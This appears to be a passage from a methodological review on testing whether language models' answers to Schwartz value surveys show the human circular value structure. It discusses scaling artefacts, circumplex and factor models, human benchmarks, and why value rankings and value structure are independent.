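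Van Eck and colleagues found the same problem in real data. They mapped authors, journals and keywords by how often pairs of them occurred together, and between 73 and 89 percent of the pairs never did. These equal zeros made the maps form nearly perfect circles that had no basis in the subject matter, with stress values of 0.12 to 0.16. They did not see such circles with fewer than about 100 items, so 19 values are unlikely to form one by accident. The values could well form a roughly round scatter, but this would be evidence of Schwartz's structure only if the labels also fell in the right order.

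In ordinal multidimensional scaling, when two dissimilarities are equal, the program may either keep the matching distances on the map equal or let them differ without adding to the stress. If it lets them differ, any map fits a table of identical dissimilarities with zero stress. Human samples rarely produce exact ties, but a handful of nearly identical model runs could, so a low stress value means little unless the researcher also reports how the program treated ties.

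Small numbers of respondents also produce rings. With three respondents, the values always fall exactly on a circle if the researcher uses √(2(1 − r)) as the distance, so the hexagon above was bound to be round and only the order of its values was informative. This happens because each value is described by three scores, and once those scores are standardized to a mean of zero and a fixed spread, all the possible points lie on one circle. With four respondents the points lie on the surface of a sphere, and each further respondent adds a dimension, so a circle is no longer guaranteed. A study that treats six models as six respondents still has very little data for estimating 171 correlations.

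Larger samples reduce the noise but don't remove it. The correlation between two unrelated values typically differs from zero by about 0.14 with 50 respondents and by about 0.014 with 5,000. An ordinary map doesn't show this noise because it plots each value as a single dot. *Confidence Sets for Multidimensional Scaling* (2025) describes how to draw a region of uncertainty around each dot, and shows that the pattern of noise in the dissimilarities can change what a reader should infer from the map. *Package {smacof}* (2024) includes two simpler checks: the bootstrap, which resamples the data many times to see how far the points move, and the jackknife, which leaves out one part of the data at a time.

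### What centring does to the correlations

The correlation of about −0.06 that centring creates between 19 unrelated values, mentioned earlier, comes from a short calculation. Suppose k values have independent scores with the same variance, v. Subtracting a respondent's average from each score leaves a variance of v(1 − 1/k). It also gives each pair of values a covariance of −v/k, because both scores have lost the same average and each of them had contributed to it. The correlation is the ratio of the two:

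r = (−v/k) / (v(1 − 1/k)) = −1/(k − 1)

Every pair gets the same correlation only because the variances are equal. If value i has variance vᵢ and the 19 variances average v̄, the covariance of values i and j after centring is (v̄ − vᵢ − vⱼ)/19, which is positive when their two variances add up to less than the average. For example, if nine of 19 unrelated values have a standard deviation of 1 and the other ten have a standard deviation of 0.2, then after centring any two low-variance values correlate at +0.35, any two high-variance values at −0.09, and one of each at −0.12. The map would show a tight cluster of low-variance values that doesn't reflect compatible goals.

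This matters more for models than for people. A model that gives benevolence and universalism items the highest rating in nearly every run will have very little variance on those two values, which are neighbours in Schwartz's theory. Centring would then create a positive correlation between them, and some of the expected structure would be an artefact of centring.

The extreme case is a value that never varies. If a model rates all the items for two values at 6 in every run, the correlation between their raw scores is undefined, because the formula would divide by zero. Centring hides this problem because it turns both scores into 6 minus the average of that run, so the two values correlate at +1. The software reports no error, and the two values land on the same spot on the map. Researchers can catch this only by checking the raw variances first. They should then leave out constant values,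 even though the map will be missing part of the circle.

### How regularly people show the circle

The early evidence comes from Schwartz's older survey of 56 named values. In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, Schwartz (1994) reports separate maps for 97 samples from 44 countries, with 25,863 respondents, most of them in samples of teachers or students. The maps came from smallest space analysis, an ordinal form of MDS, and showed each of the 56 items as a point. Schwartz then drew boundaries around the items that belonged to each of the ten values and compared the order of the regions with the theory. Drawing the boundaries leaves some room for judgement, although he required that at least 70 percent of the items in a region had been assigned to that value in advance.

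Openness to change lay opposite conservation in 96 of the 97 samples, and self-transcendence lay opposite self-enhancement in 94. The detailed order of the values was less regular. Schwartz counted the moves, or swaps of adjacent regions, needed to produce the predicted circle, with half a move for putting tradition behind conformity. Only ten samples needed no moves, and the median was 1.7. Fewer than five moves were enough for 88 percent of samples, and all but one needed fewer than seven, the threshold for doing better than a random order at the 5 percent level. European and other Western samples matched somewhat better than those from the Far East and South America. Schwartz concluded that the exact order of all ten values is not universal but that the circle is a reasonable approximation in the vast majority of samples.

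Many of the irregularities came from mixing between neighbouring values. All ten values had their own regions in only 29 percent of the samples. The figure rose to 84 percent when Schwartz also accepted regions shared by two neighbouring values. The theory predicts this mixing because its boundaries between values are drawn for convenience.

Schwartz has also changed the predicted order in response to the data. He moved tradition outside conformity because it appeared there on the average map of the first 36 samples. Later researchers similarly adopted the observed order of benevolence and universalism. Data that led to a revision can't independently test it, so later samples are a better test.

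Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz (2011), in *The Structural Organization of Human Values*, ran one such test using a 21-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire and 71 nationally representative samples from 32 countries. Their analyses supported the circle across countries and over time, though they concluded that it "fits somewhat less well in less developed societies". Strack and Dobewall later re-examined that conclusion with 98 samples.

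The 49 groups that answered the PVQ-RR provide the most relevant benchmark for models. Their pooled map had no reversals, but some values were off the ring. Societal security lay towards the centre because it correlated more positively with universalism than its position predicts. Both values involve concern for the wider society. Tradition lay slightly outside the ring. Face and humility, the two values new in the refined theory, filled what would otherwise have been the largest gaps.

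Schwartz and Cieciuch then rotated each group's own map to the pooled one:

| | Social against personal focus (horizontal axis) | Growth against self-protection (vertical axis) |
|---|---|---|
| Average congruence | 0.964 | 0.930 |
| Standard deviation | 0.021 | 0.044 |
| Groups above 0.90 | 49 of 49 | 40 of 49 |
| Groups below 0.85 | None | Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines |

A model with coefficients around 0.95 would therefore resemble the pooled map about as closely as a typical human group does, and one at 0.85 on the vertical axis would be near the edge of the human range. Coefficients on the vertical axis were higher in more developed countries, with a correlation of 0.48 between congruence and the Human Development Index. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that development gives people more freedom to choose goals of personal growth. Another possible explanation they mention is that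 the questionnaire measures achievement and power less well in some groups.

The choice of questionnaire makes a large difference. When Schwartz and Cieciuch reduced the PVQ-RR to the ten original values, congruence averaged 0.953 over the two axes. They compare this with an average of 0.525 in a similar analysis of 53 samples of teachers who had answered the older survey. Random labels on an evenly spaced ring of ten values would give roughly 0.4. A poor match between a model's map and the human one may therefore reflect the questionnaire as much as the model. But the circle does not depend entirely on Schwartz's wording. In *Do the PVQ and the IRVS Scales for Personal Values Support Schwartz's Value Circle...*, Borg, Hermann and colleagues applied the methods normally used for his questionnaire to data from one that sociologists had developed independently, and obtained similar and robust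 solutions.

Some human samples depart much further from the theory. *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China* started its scaling program from the 19 values in the theoretical order, which should have favoured the circle, but only 12 ended up where the theory predicts. Hedonism and stimulation had swapped places, interpersonal conformity lay inside the tradition region, and the two benevolence values had swapped places with both universalism and security.

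## Confirmatory tests of the circular order

Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012), in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, criticize most of the earlier evidence for the circle because it depends on researchers judging MDS maps by eye. An MDS program will draw a map from any data, so the theory fails only if someone judges that too many values are out of place, and researchers can disagree about how many is too many.

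In a confirmatory test, the researcher fixes a pattern before seeing the data and then measures how far the data depart from it. Some of these tests concern only the questionnaire items, so a model could pass them without its values forming a circle.

### Factor analysis tests the items

Confirmatory factor analysis asks whether each item measures the value that its author intended. It treats a rating x as the result of an unobserved value f and of everything else that affects the answer, e:

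x = λf + e

The loading λ is the strength of the link between the item and the value. The researcher specifies which items load on which value and sets all other loadings to zero. A program then estimates the remaining loadings and the correlations between the values. It also compares the item correlations the model implies with the observed ones.

A common measure of the mismatch is the root mean square error of approximation:

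RMSEA = √(max(χ² − df, 0) / (df(N − 1)))

Here χ² is the overall discrepancy, N is the number of respondents, and df is the number of observed correlations minus the number of quantities the program estimates from them. Zero is the best score, and researchers usually want 0.06 or less, or 0.08 or less by a more lenient standard. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits than a baseline in which nothing correlates. It runs from 0 to 1, and the usual minimum is 0.90 or 0.95.

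A good fit does not show that the values form a circle, because the model normally allows any correlations between them. If the hedonism items rise and fall together, for example, the model can fit well even if hedonism correlates most strongly with tradition. Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014), in *A Hierarchical Structure of Basic Human Values*, used factor analysis to test whether narrow values combine into broader ones. Those groupings could be correct whatever their order around the circle.

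Factor analysis can also fail even when the values do form a circle. Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz, in *Operationalizing the Theory of Human Values*, report that the first factor analyses of a short questionnaire in the European Social Survey did not clearly separate the ten values. Some overlap is expected under the theory, which also predicts that neighbouring values can share a region on a map.

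In *Evaluating the structure of human values with confirmatory factor analysis* (2004), Schwartz and Boehnke adapted the method to test a circular order. They forced the correlations between values to follow a table of numbers that fall and then rise again around the circle. With that constraint, the wrong order does produce a poor fit.

### Browne's model makes correlation depend on angle

Michael Browne's circumplex model, published in 1992, gives every value i an angle θᵢ on the circle. The correlation between values i and j is then

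rᵢⱼ = ζᵢζⱼ ρ(θᵢ − θⱼ), where ρ(θ) = β₀ + β₁cos θ + β₂cos 2θ + … + βₘcos mθ

The weights β are never negative and add up to 1. Each ζ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely a value follows the circle. A value with a low ζ sits nearer the centre.

The six invented values in the previous section are the simplest case. They are 60 degrees apart, every ζ is 1 and all the weight is on β₁, so neighbours correlate at cos 60° = 0.5, values two places apart at −0.5 and opposites at −1. If half of the weight moves to β₀, these correlations become 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Opposite values no longer correlate negatively, but the values fit a circle just as well. Raw scores often show this pattern because answering habits raise all the correlations.

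Researchers can either space the ten values equally, with neighboring values 36 degrees apart, or let the program estimate each angle. Steinmetz and colleagues used free spacing, which is the appropriate test because the theory predicts only the order. But when the angles are free, the estimated order can differ from the predicted one. A good fit therefore shows that some circle describes the data, and the researcher still has to check whether its order matches Schwartz's.

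The number of values also affects whether the model can be tested. Ten values have 45 correlations. With three cosine terms, the program estimates 22 quantities: nine angles (the tenth is the reference point), ten ζ values and three independent weights. This leaves 23 degrees of freedom for testing the model. Five values have only ten correlations, and even a model with one cosine term has ten quantities to estimate (four angles, five ζ values and one weight), which leaves no degrees of freedom for a test.

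### Randomisation tests count order relations

A randomisation test can check the circular order without an equation. The researcher lists every prediction of the form "this pair should correlate more strongly than that pair" and counts how many hold. Schwartz and Boehnke cite RANDALL, a program for this test that Tracey published in 1997.

Suppose a new set of respondents produces these correlations between the same six values:

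| Distance on the circle | Correlations |
|---|---|
| Neighbours | Self-direction–hedonism 0.40, hedonism–power 0.35, power–security 0.10, security–conformity 0.45, conformity–benevolence 0.30, benevolence–self-direction 0.05 |
| Two places apart | Self-direction–power −0.10, hedonism–security −0.20, power–conformity −0.15, security–benevolence 0.15, conformity–self-direction −0.30, benevolence–hedonism −0.25 |
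| Opposites | Self-direction–security −0.50, hedonism–conformity −0.22, power–benevolence −0.45 |

Every correlation in the first row should exceed all those in the second and third (36 + 18 comparisons), and every one in the second should exceed all those in the third (18 more). Of these 72 predictions, 68 hold. The four failures occur because security–benevolence is higher than two of the neighbouring pairs and hedonism–conformity is higher than two of the pairs that are two places apart. The usual index subtracts failures from successes and divides by the total, which gives (68 − 4) / 72 = 0.89.

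The researcher then repeats the count for all 60 possible circular orders of the six values. No other order does as well, so the p-value is 1/60, or about 0.017, the lowest that six values allow. With nineteen values, there are 12,996 predictions and far more possible orders, so even a mediocre circle would easily beat chance, which makes the index more informative than the p-value.

This version of the test is stricter than Schwartz's theory because it assumes roughly equal spacing. The two failures involving security–benevolence would be consistent with the predicted order if the gaps between power and security and between benevolence and self-direction were unusually wide.

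### How well people fit the circle

Schwartz and Boehnke found support for the circle in answers to Schwartz's older survey. But they pooled the correlations from 46 samples, so their test could not show whether the circle held in each culture. *A Test of the Quasi-Circumplex Structure of Human Values* (Perrinjaquet and colleagues, 2007) applied constrained factor analysis and Browne's model to answers to the same survey from a French and a Swiss sample. It reports little support for the circle, mainly because the survey did not measure the values distinctly enough.

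Steinmetz and colleagues tried to resolve the question with 318 correlation tables from 251,239 people in 65 countries, who answered either the older survey or a version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire. They sorted the tables into eight clusters with similar correlations and fitted Browne's model to each cluster. The labels below describe the most common kinds of sample in each cluster, and the last column gives the estimated correlation between opposite points on the circle.

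| Cluster | RMSEA | Match with Schwartz's order | Correlation of opposites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern European and Latin American students | 0.046 | Very good | −0.11 |
| German-speaking and Nordic, European Social Survey | 0.057 | Good | −0.20 |
| Southern European and English-speaking | 0.000 | Good | 0.04 |
| Nordic students | Not available | Good | −1.00 |
| European, other surveys | 0.094 | Good | −0.03 |
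| English-speaking and Latin American, mostly older survey | 0.038 | Bad | 0.62 |
| Eastern European, European Social Survey | 0.080 | Very bad | 0.11 |
| Mixed | 0.092 | Very bad | 0.32 |

Only the first three clusters, with 151 of the 318 tables, have both an acceptable RMSEA and roughly the right order. Even in two of these clusters, self-direction fell between hedonism and stimulation, but those values were so close together that the difference from the right order is marginal. In the last two clusters, the values formed two clumps, with openness and self-enhancement on one side and conservation and self-transcendence on the other.

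The cluster of mostly older surveys shows why fit and order need separate checks. Its RMSEA is excellent, but all ten values lie in one half of the circle, probably because of a general tendency to rate everything high or low. The cluster of other European surveys has a good order but a poor fit.

The good results also somewhat overstate the fit. The published RMSEA values match the formula only if N is the average size of a single sample, such as 316 people in the best-fitting cluster, instead of the cluster's total of 17,077. With the total, that cluster's χ² would be about 970 instead of 17.91, and its RMSEA would be about 0.05. This fit is still acceptable, but the circle is an approximation even in the cluster where it fits best.

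It would be unreasonable to hold a language model to a standard that about half of these human data do not meet. A fairer test would fit the same free-spacing model to answers from people and from the language model, using the same questionnaire and the same number of respondents, and check whether the fit for the language model falls within the human range. The estimated angles should also put openness opposite conservation and self-transcendence opposite self-enhancement. Swaps between neighbouring values matter less, especially when the confidence intervals of their angles overlap.

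The standard fitting method fails on centred scores because each respondent's scores add up to zero, so this test needs raw scores or a different method. Small departures from the circle are also easier to detect when the answers contain less noise. A model that answers very consistently could therefore get a worse RMSEA than people whose values fit the theory no better.

### Tests on language models' value answers

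No published study appears to have fitted a circumplex model to language models' answers to a Schwartz questionnaire, although large data sets exist. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, lists a 2026 study by Zhang and Han that gave the 57-item Schwartz Value Survey to 30 models and collected more than 50,000 observations. The benchmark lists repeated trials and a correlation of 0.67 with a measure taken from inside a model as evidence of the study's validity, but neither tests the circular order. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026), which compares how respondents sort value statements, assumes the circular structure because it uses Schwartz's circle as its coordinate system.

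The closest evidence comes from the Flowers Team's *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard*, which compares 31 models, including Qwen3 and Llama 4 Scout. Each model plays 50 personas, who answer a 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire after conversations on various topics. They also answer this questionnaire and the older survey without any conversation. The Flowers Team then fits four factor models, one for each broader group of values. Opposite values never appear in the same factor model, so a good fit would not have confirmed the circular order.

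No model reached a good fit anyway. These are some of the averages:

| Model | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.845 | 0.148 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 0.777 | 0.205 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.719 | 0.262 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.698 | 0.274 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.453 | 0.464 |
| "Dummy" baseline | 0.376 | 0.592 |

These averages are hard to interpret. One model's Flowers Team CFI ranges from 0.000 after some conversations to 0.828 without any conversation. The worst entry has a CFI of exactly 0 and an RMSEA of exactly 1, which looks like a penalty for factor models that failed to produce a solution. If so, the averages partly reflect how often the analysis failed, which is a real risk with only 50 respondents. The baseline, which seems to consist of random answers, reached a Flowers Team CFI of 0.715 in one context. The CFI measures how much a model reduces misfit compared with a model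 that assumes no correlations. When nothing in the data correlates, there is almost no misfit to reduce and the CFI becomes erratic, so a single value of that size is weak evidence of good fit.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, fitted Browne's model to language model data, but not to Schwartz's values. They gave 33 models 21 different instructions, most of which told the model to hold one Schwartz value, and treated the 693 combinations as respondents. Another model scored their free-text advice on 123 values, which the researchers reduced to five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. They conclude that the results verify a circumplex. However, with five factors and free spacing, Browne's model has no degrees of freedom left unless the researchers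 add constraints. The circular diagram is therefore weak evidence that the factors form a circle, and such a circle would in any case differ from Schwartz's.

Ye and colleagues also ran a factor analysis that assigned their values to Schwartz's categories by similarity of meaning. The CFI was 0.56 for Schwartz's four broader groups and 0.23 for his ten values, compared with 0.68 for their own five factors. All three are too low for an acceptable fit. The low figures for Schwartz's categories may also reflect the automatic assignment, since the study did not use his items, and they do not measure the order of the values. A review, *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), is more positive about the group's related work on free text, which it describes as having "largely replicated" Schwartz's circle, though this is a looser claim than passing a test of fit.

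### What personality questionnaires add

More researchers have fitted factor models to language models' answers about personality. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 60-item questionnaire on five traits, with 100 personas per model. The table shows the CFI when each model could see its earlier answers:

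| Respondents | One factor per trait | Three sub-factors per trait | All five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 (a different questionnaire) |
| GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Llama 2 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.32 |

The simplest factor model was a similarly poor fit for the GPT-4 and human data. Adding the three sub-factors brought the human data close to an acceptable fit but made GPT-4's fit much worse. Cronbach's alpha did not reveal this difference, as it was 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.94 for Llama 2, both higher than the human 0.87. Consistent answers to related items therefore do not guarantee a human-like structure.

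*Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) used a different questionnaire, a 60-item personality inventory, and collected about 400 sets of answers from each of three GPT models. The factor model fitted the answers of 365 people only moderately (CFI 0.75, RMSEA 0.07). For GPT-3.5 it produced impossible correlations above 1, and for GPT-4 it found no solution. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, so the analysis could not be run. These were repeated runs without personas, so the failures may be due more to a lack of variation than to the wrong structure.

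These results may not extend to values. Personality questionnaires contain pairs of opposite items, such as being introverted and extraverted, and Sühr and colleagues found that models often agreed with both. This undermines a factor model of personality, but the PVQ-RR has no reversed items. A tendency to agree would mostly raise all the correlations between its items together, which Browne's model can account for through β₀. The models they tested are also old. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), larger and instruction-tuned models already showed more of the expected structure, although size made little difference among most of the Qwen3 models on the leaderboard.

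A more recent result suggests that models may get the pattern right but exaggerate it. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) compared correlations between psychological traits in model-generated and human data. The model correlations followed the human ones but were stronger in every model tested, by a factor of about 1.4 for Gemini 2.5. In 1,000 random shuffles of the model correlations, the match was almost never as close. If the same held for values, opposite values would conflict more sharply in a model than in people, but the model would pass a randomisation test as easily as people do, because multiplying every correlation by 1.4 leaves their order unchanged.

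## Why a shared ranking and a shared circle are independent

Multidimensional scaling, Browne's model and the randomisation test all start from correlations, and calculating a correlation removes each value's average. These methods therefore cannot detect which values a group of respondents considers important. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, call the ranking a first-order statistic of the answers and the correlations second-order statistics.

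The argument that neither implies the other has three premises:

1. A value's place in the ranking depends only on its average across respondents.
2. The correlation between two values depends only on how far each respondent lies above or below those averages.
3. If every respondent's score on a value rises by the same amount, the average rises by that amount and nobody's distance from it changes.

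The averages could therefore be in any order without changing any of the correlations. Conversely, shuffling the conservation scores among respondents would change their correlations with the other values but not their average.

The argument also holds for centred scores. If all respondents rate one of the 19 values a point higher, each respondent's average rises by 1/19 of a point, so the correlations between centred scores don't change.

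Survey researchers rely on the same reasoning when they compare countries. A translation that makes an item easier to agree with can raise everyone's rating of it, which shifts the average but not the covariances. Comparisons of averages therefore need scalar invariance, which the data from the 49 groups lacked, while comparisons of covariances need only a weaker form of invariance. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014) reports that in eight countries all 19 values passed the test for the weaker form, but only ten passed a strict scalar test. Similarly, if a quirk of wording led a model to rate humility a point higher in every run, humility would move up the model's ranking, but the model's circle would not change.

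### An equation that separates the two

A simple equation puts the averages and the circle in different terms:

x(i,k) = m(i) + a cos(θ(i) − φ(k)) + noise

Here x(i,k) is respondent k's score on value i, and m(i) is the general importance of that value in the group. The angle θ(i) is the value's position on the circle, and φ(k) is the direction in which the respondent leans. The cosine is 1 for a value in that direction and −1 for the opposite value. A respondent who leans towards stimulation therefore scores above the group on stimulation and its neighbours, and below the group on conformity. The number a sets the strength of the leanings.

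Suppose that the respondents lean evenly in all directions. The cosines for any one value then cancel out across respondents, and its average is m(i), whatever the angles. The covariance of two values comes from multiplying their cosine terms:

cos(θ(i) − φ) cos(θ(j) − φ) = ½ cos(θ(i) − θ(j)) + ½ cos(θ(i) + θ(j) − 2φ)

The last term also cancels out across respondents. The covariance is therefore (a²/2) cos(θ(i) − θ(j)), which doesn't contain m at all.

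Noise with the same variance σ² for every value multiplies every correlation by a²/(a² + 2σ²), which weakens the pattern but does not change its order. (This is the simplest case of Browne's model, with all the weight on β₁ and ζ² equal to that fraction.) *Value Faces* (2026), which scored the values people showed in their conversations, reports a weak pattern of this kind. The correlations fell steadily with distance around the circle, from 0.26 for adjacent values to −0.17 for opposite ones.

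### Four respondents and two opposite rankings

Four respondents are enough to show the effect. They lean towards 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which are the positions of openness to change, self-transcendence, conservation and self-enhancement. The strength a is 1, and there is no noise. Samples A and B differ only in m:

| Sample | Respondent leans towards | Openness | Self-transcendence | Conservation | Self-enhancement |
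|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Openness (0°) | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| A | Self-transcendence (90°) | 4 | 6 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| A | Conservation (180°) | 3 | 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| A | Self-enhancement (270°) | 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| A | **Average** | **4** | **5** | **3.5** | **2.5** |
| B | Openness (0°) | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 5 |
| B | Self-transcendence (90°) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 4 |
| B | Conservation (180°) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |
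| B | Self-enhancement (270°) | 3.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 6 |
| B | **Average** | **3.5** | **2.5** | **4** | **5** |

Sample A ranks self-transcendence first and self-enhancement last, as most human groups do. Sample B has the reverse order, so the rank correlation between the two is −1. Yet every correlation between values is the same in both samples. Openness and conservation correlate at −1, as do self-transcendence and self-enhancement, and each neighbouring pair correlates at 0. An MDS program would draw the same square for both samples.

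A second sample can have the same averages as sample A but with conservation rising and falling with openness. Its four conservation scores are 4.5, 3.5, 2.5 and 3.5, which are sample A's scores in a different order, so their average is still 3.5 and the ranking doesn't change. But openness and conservation now correlate at +1, and they appear at the same point on the map instead of on opposite sides. Centring changes some of the other correlations in this sample but leaves this one at +1.

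### The four combinations

The same change to sample B produces a group with neither the human ranking nor the human circle. The averages in the table follow the order openness, self-transcendence, conservation, self-enhancement:

| Human ranking? | Human circle? | Averages | Correlation of openness and conservation | A case that comes close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 4, 5, 3.5, 2.5 | −1 | Models that Rozen and colleagues told to answer as a person who holds one named value |
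| Yes | No | 4, 5, 3.5, 2.5 | +1 | Gemini Pro in the same experiment, when it answered under a series of personal names |
| No | Yes | 3.5, 2.5, 4, 5 | −1 | The questionnaire items that Pellert and colleagues mapped by meaning, which have no ranking at all |
| No | No | 3.5, 2.5, 4, 5 | +1 | GPT-4 in the experiment by Rozen and colleagues, with only the standard instructions |

Some groups of people also rank values differently but still show a recognisable circle. Students in Ghana and the Philippines put conformity first, and their averages correlate with those of students elsewhere at only 0.66 and 0.69. Schwartz and Bardi checked the structure of all 123 of their samples. Several values failed to separate in six samples, none from Ghana or the Philippines. Rankings can also shift within a group. According to *Value development during adolescence* (2019), adolescents come to care more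 about self-focused values and less about other-focused ones, but their value system stays intact.

Rankings and circles may still be related in practice. The six problematic samples came from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda, and the students in Fiji, Nigeria and Uganda had the three rankings least like the pan-cultural hierarchy. Schwartz and Bardi attribute part of that mismatch to unreliable answers, which can distort both the averages and the correlations. Ghana and the Philippines were also among the three groups that matched the pooled circle worst on one axis in the later PVQ-RR data. A language model that learned from human writing might pick up both the ranking and the circle from the same texts. If so, finding one would make the other more likely, but researchers would still have to measure both.

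### When a scale runs out of room

The third premise assumes that there is always room to raise everyone's score, but a six-point scale has a top and a bottom. Mestdagh (2017), in *Sidelining the mean*, proves that a bounded scale limits how much scores can vary around a given average. On a scale from 0 to 1 with many respondents, the variance cannot exceed the average multiplied by one minus the average. For a scale from 1 to 6 and an average of m, this becomes

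maximum variance = (6 − m)(m − 1)

The standard deviation can therefore be as high as 2.5 at an average of 3.5, but at most 1.5 at 5.5, 0.7 at 5.9 and zero at 6. The same arithmetic exposes errors in published data. *The data are on a 1-5 scale, the mean is 4.61* (2024) discusses a reported standard deviation of 1.64, when the highest possible for that scale and mean is about 1.19.

In sample A, the respondent who leans towards self-transcendence already gives it a 6. If m for self-transcendence rises from 5 to 5.5 and the questionnaire caps answers at 6, the correlation between self-transcendence and self-enhancement weakens from −1 to −0.97. At an m of 6, the correlation is −0.82. At an m of 7, all four respondents answer 6, so the correlation can't be calculated. The order of the values is the same throughout, so the damage to the circle comes from the average being close to the limit,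 not from the ranking.

Opposite values that both have high averages are a more serious problem. Their scores, X and Y, cannot exceed 6, so the product (6 − X)(6 − Y) is never negative, and the covariance of X and Y cannot fall below −(6 − m(X))(6 − m(Y)). For example, if self-direction and conformity both average 5.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation between their raw scores cannot fall below −0.04 / 0.25 = −0.16. When a model rates both values this highly, its scores can therefore show almost none of the conflict between them. The circle would appear to be missing, although a questionnaire with more room at the top might reveal one.

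### When respondents lean the same way

The averages equal m(i) only if the respondents lean evenly in all directions. If they bunch together, the average score on value i becomes

m(i) + aR cos(θ(i) − φ̄)

where φ̄ is the direction in which the group leans overall and R, between 0 and 1, measures how tightly it bunches. Some of the ranking now comes from the circle.

Suppose three of six respondents lean towards self-transcendence, one leans towards each of the other three groups of values, and m is 4 for every value. Self-transcendence then averages 4.33, openness and conservation 4.00, and self-enhancement 3.67. The group's ranking resembles the human one at the top and bottom, even though m is the same for every value. The correlations are still −1 for opposites and 0 for neighbours.

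Tighter bunching also affects the circle. Suppose respondents' leanings are spread evenly within 30 degrees of self-transcendence, with a = 1 and a noise variance of 0.05. Some still lean slightly towards openness and others towards conservation, so those two values correlate at −0.63. But respondents hardly differ in how far they favour self-transcendence over self-enhancement, so the correlation between those two shrinks to −0.03. A set of uniformly kind personas could produce this result. Because they all lean the same way, their averages would strongly favour benevolence and universalism over power, but their correlations would barely show the opposition between those values and power.

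People are also unevenly spread. Zhang and colleagues sorted World Values Survey respondents into five clusters. One, with 24.4 percent of them, has a low and nearly flat profile across all ten values, while the smallest, with about 10.5 percent, is high in stimulation, power and self-direction. They attribute differences between national profiles to each country's mix of clusters. Their scoring method failed to recover the known human ranking, so the clusters may not be reliable, but a country's averages do depend on its mix of people.

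A shared lean could explain only a limited part of the pan-cultural hierarchy. If the ten values are equally spaced in the 1992 order, the best-fitting single wave around the circle accounts for about 34 percent of the variation in Schwartz and Bardi's general-population averages. The same fit to ten random numbers would account for 22 percent on average. The wave peaks between benevolence and universalism, as expected, but much of the ranking doesn't follow the circle. For example, self-direction and security have almost the same average even though they are opposed on the circle, while the averages for achievement and power, which are neighbours, differ by 1.50.

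The circle has more to do with how priorities change. In the equation, when a respondent's leaning turns, scores on neighbouring values tend to move together and scores on opposite values tend to move in opposite directions. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* reports that changes in the 19 values mirrored the circle. *Middle childhood development in personal values* (2024) found that compatible values changed in similar directions and conflicting values in opposite ones. If many respondents turn the same way, the group's averages also follow this pattern. The circle then helps predict which way the ranking will shift, but not what the ranking was to begin with.

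### When respondents have to rank the values

Some methods make respondents choose between values instead of rating each one separately. *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, for example, uses Q-sorts, in which people and models prioritise statements under the same constraints. Forced choices prevent a respondent from rating everything highly, but they also violate the third premise, because moving one value up a ranking moves another down.

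With a complete ranking of n values, the link between averages and variation is exact. Every respondent uses the ranks 1 to n once each, so the squared distances of those ranks from the middle rank always add up to n(n² − 1)/12. Across a group, this fixed total divides into two parts:

n(n² − 1)/12 = squared distances of the average ranks from the middle + variances of the individual ranks

For four values, the squared deviations of the ranks from their mean total 5. If all respondents agree on the order, the average ranks are 1, 2, 3 and 4, which account for all of that total and leave no variance between respondents. Average ranks of 1.5, 2, 3 and 3.5 account for half of it. The more a group agrees on its priorities, the less variation remains for estimating the circle.

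Under forced ranking, the formula fixes the total variance but not which values vary together, so the two findings are not equivalent. But researchers who want to test the ranking and the circle separately are better off using ratings that are not near the ends of the scale.

### Is structure without priorities a value system?

A critic could accept the arithmetic and still deny that samples A and B share a value system. Schwartz's theory treats order of importance as a defining feature of values. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) describes a person's or culture's values, ordered by importance, as a system of priorities that characterises that person or culture. Schwartz (2022) adds that the relative importance of several values guides action. The average member of sample A cares far more about other people's welfare than about status, and the average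 member of sample B has the opposite priorities. They would make opposite choices in many situations, so it seems odd to call their value systems the same because the two samples share a pattern of correlations.

The critic is right that the term "human-like values" claims too much when a model's answers show only the circle. Such answers are evidence of a human-like value structure, but Daniel, Döring and Cieciuch, in *Development of intraindividual value structures in middle childhood*, expect a value system to involve both valuing related motivations similarly and setting priorities between conflicting ones. By the same standard, finding only the ranking does not establish a human-like value system either.

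Schwartz's definition requires a respondent to have some order of priorities, but it doesn't have to be the pan-cultural order. Everyone in sample B has an order of priorities. If a shared value system required a shared order, many people from the same country would not share a value system. Neither would the members of sample A, where one respondent puts openness well above conservation and another does the reverse. Cieciuch and his co-authors, who include Schwartz, distinguish value hierarchies from value structure and say that the theory's central claim is about structure.

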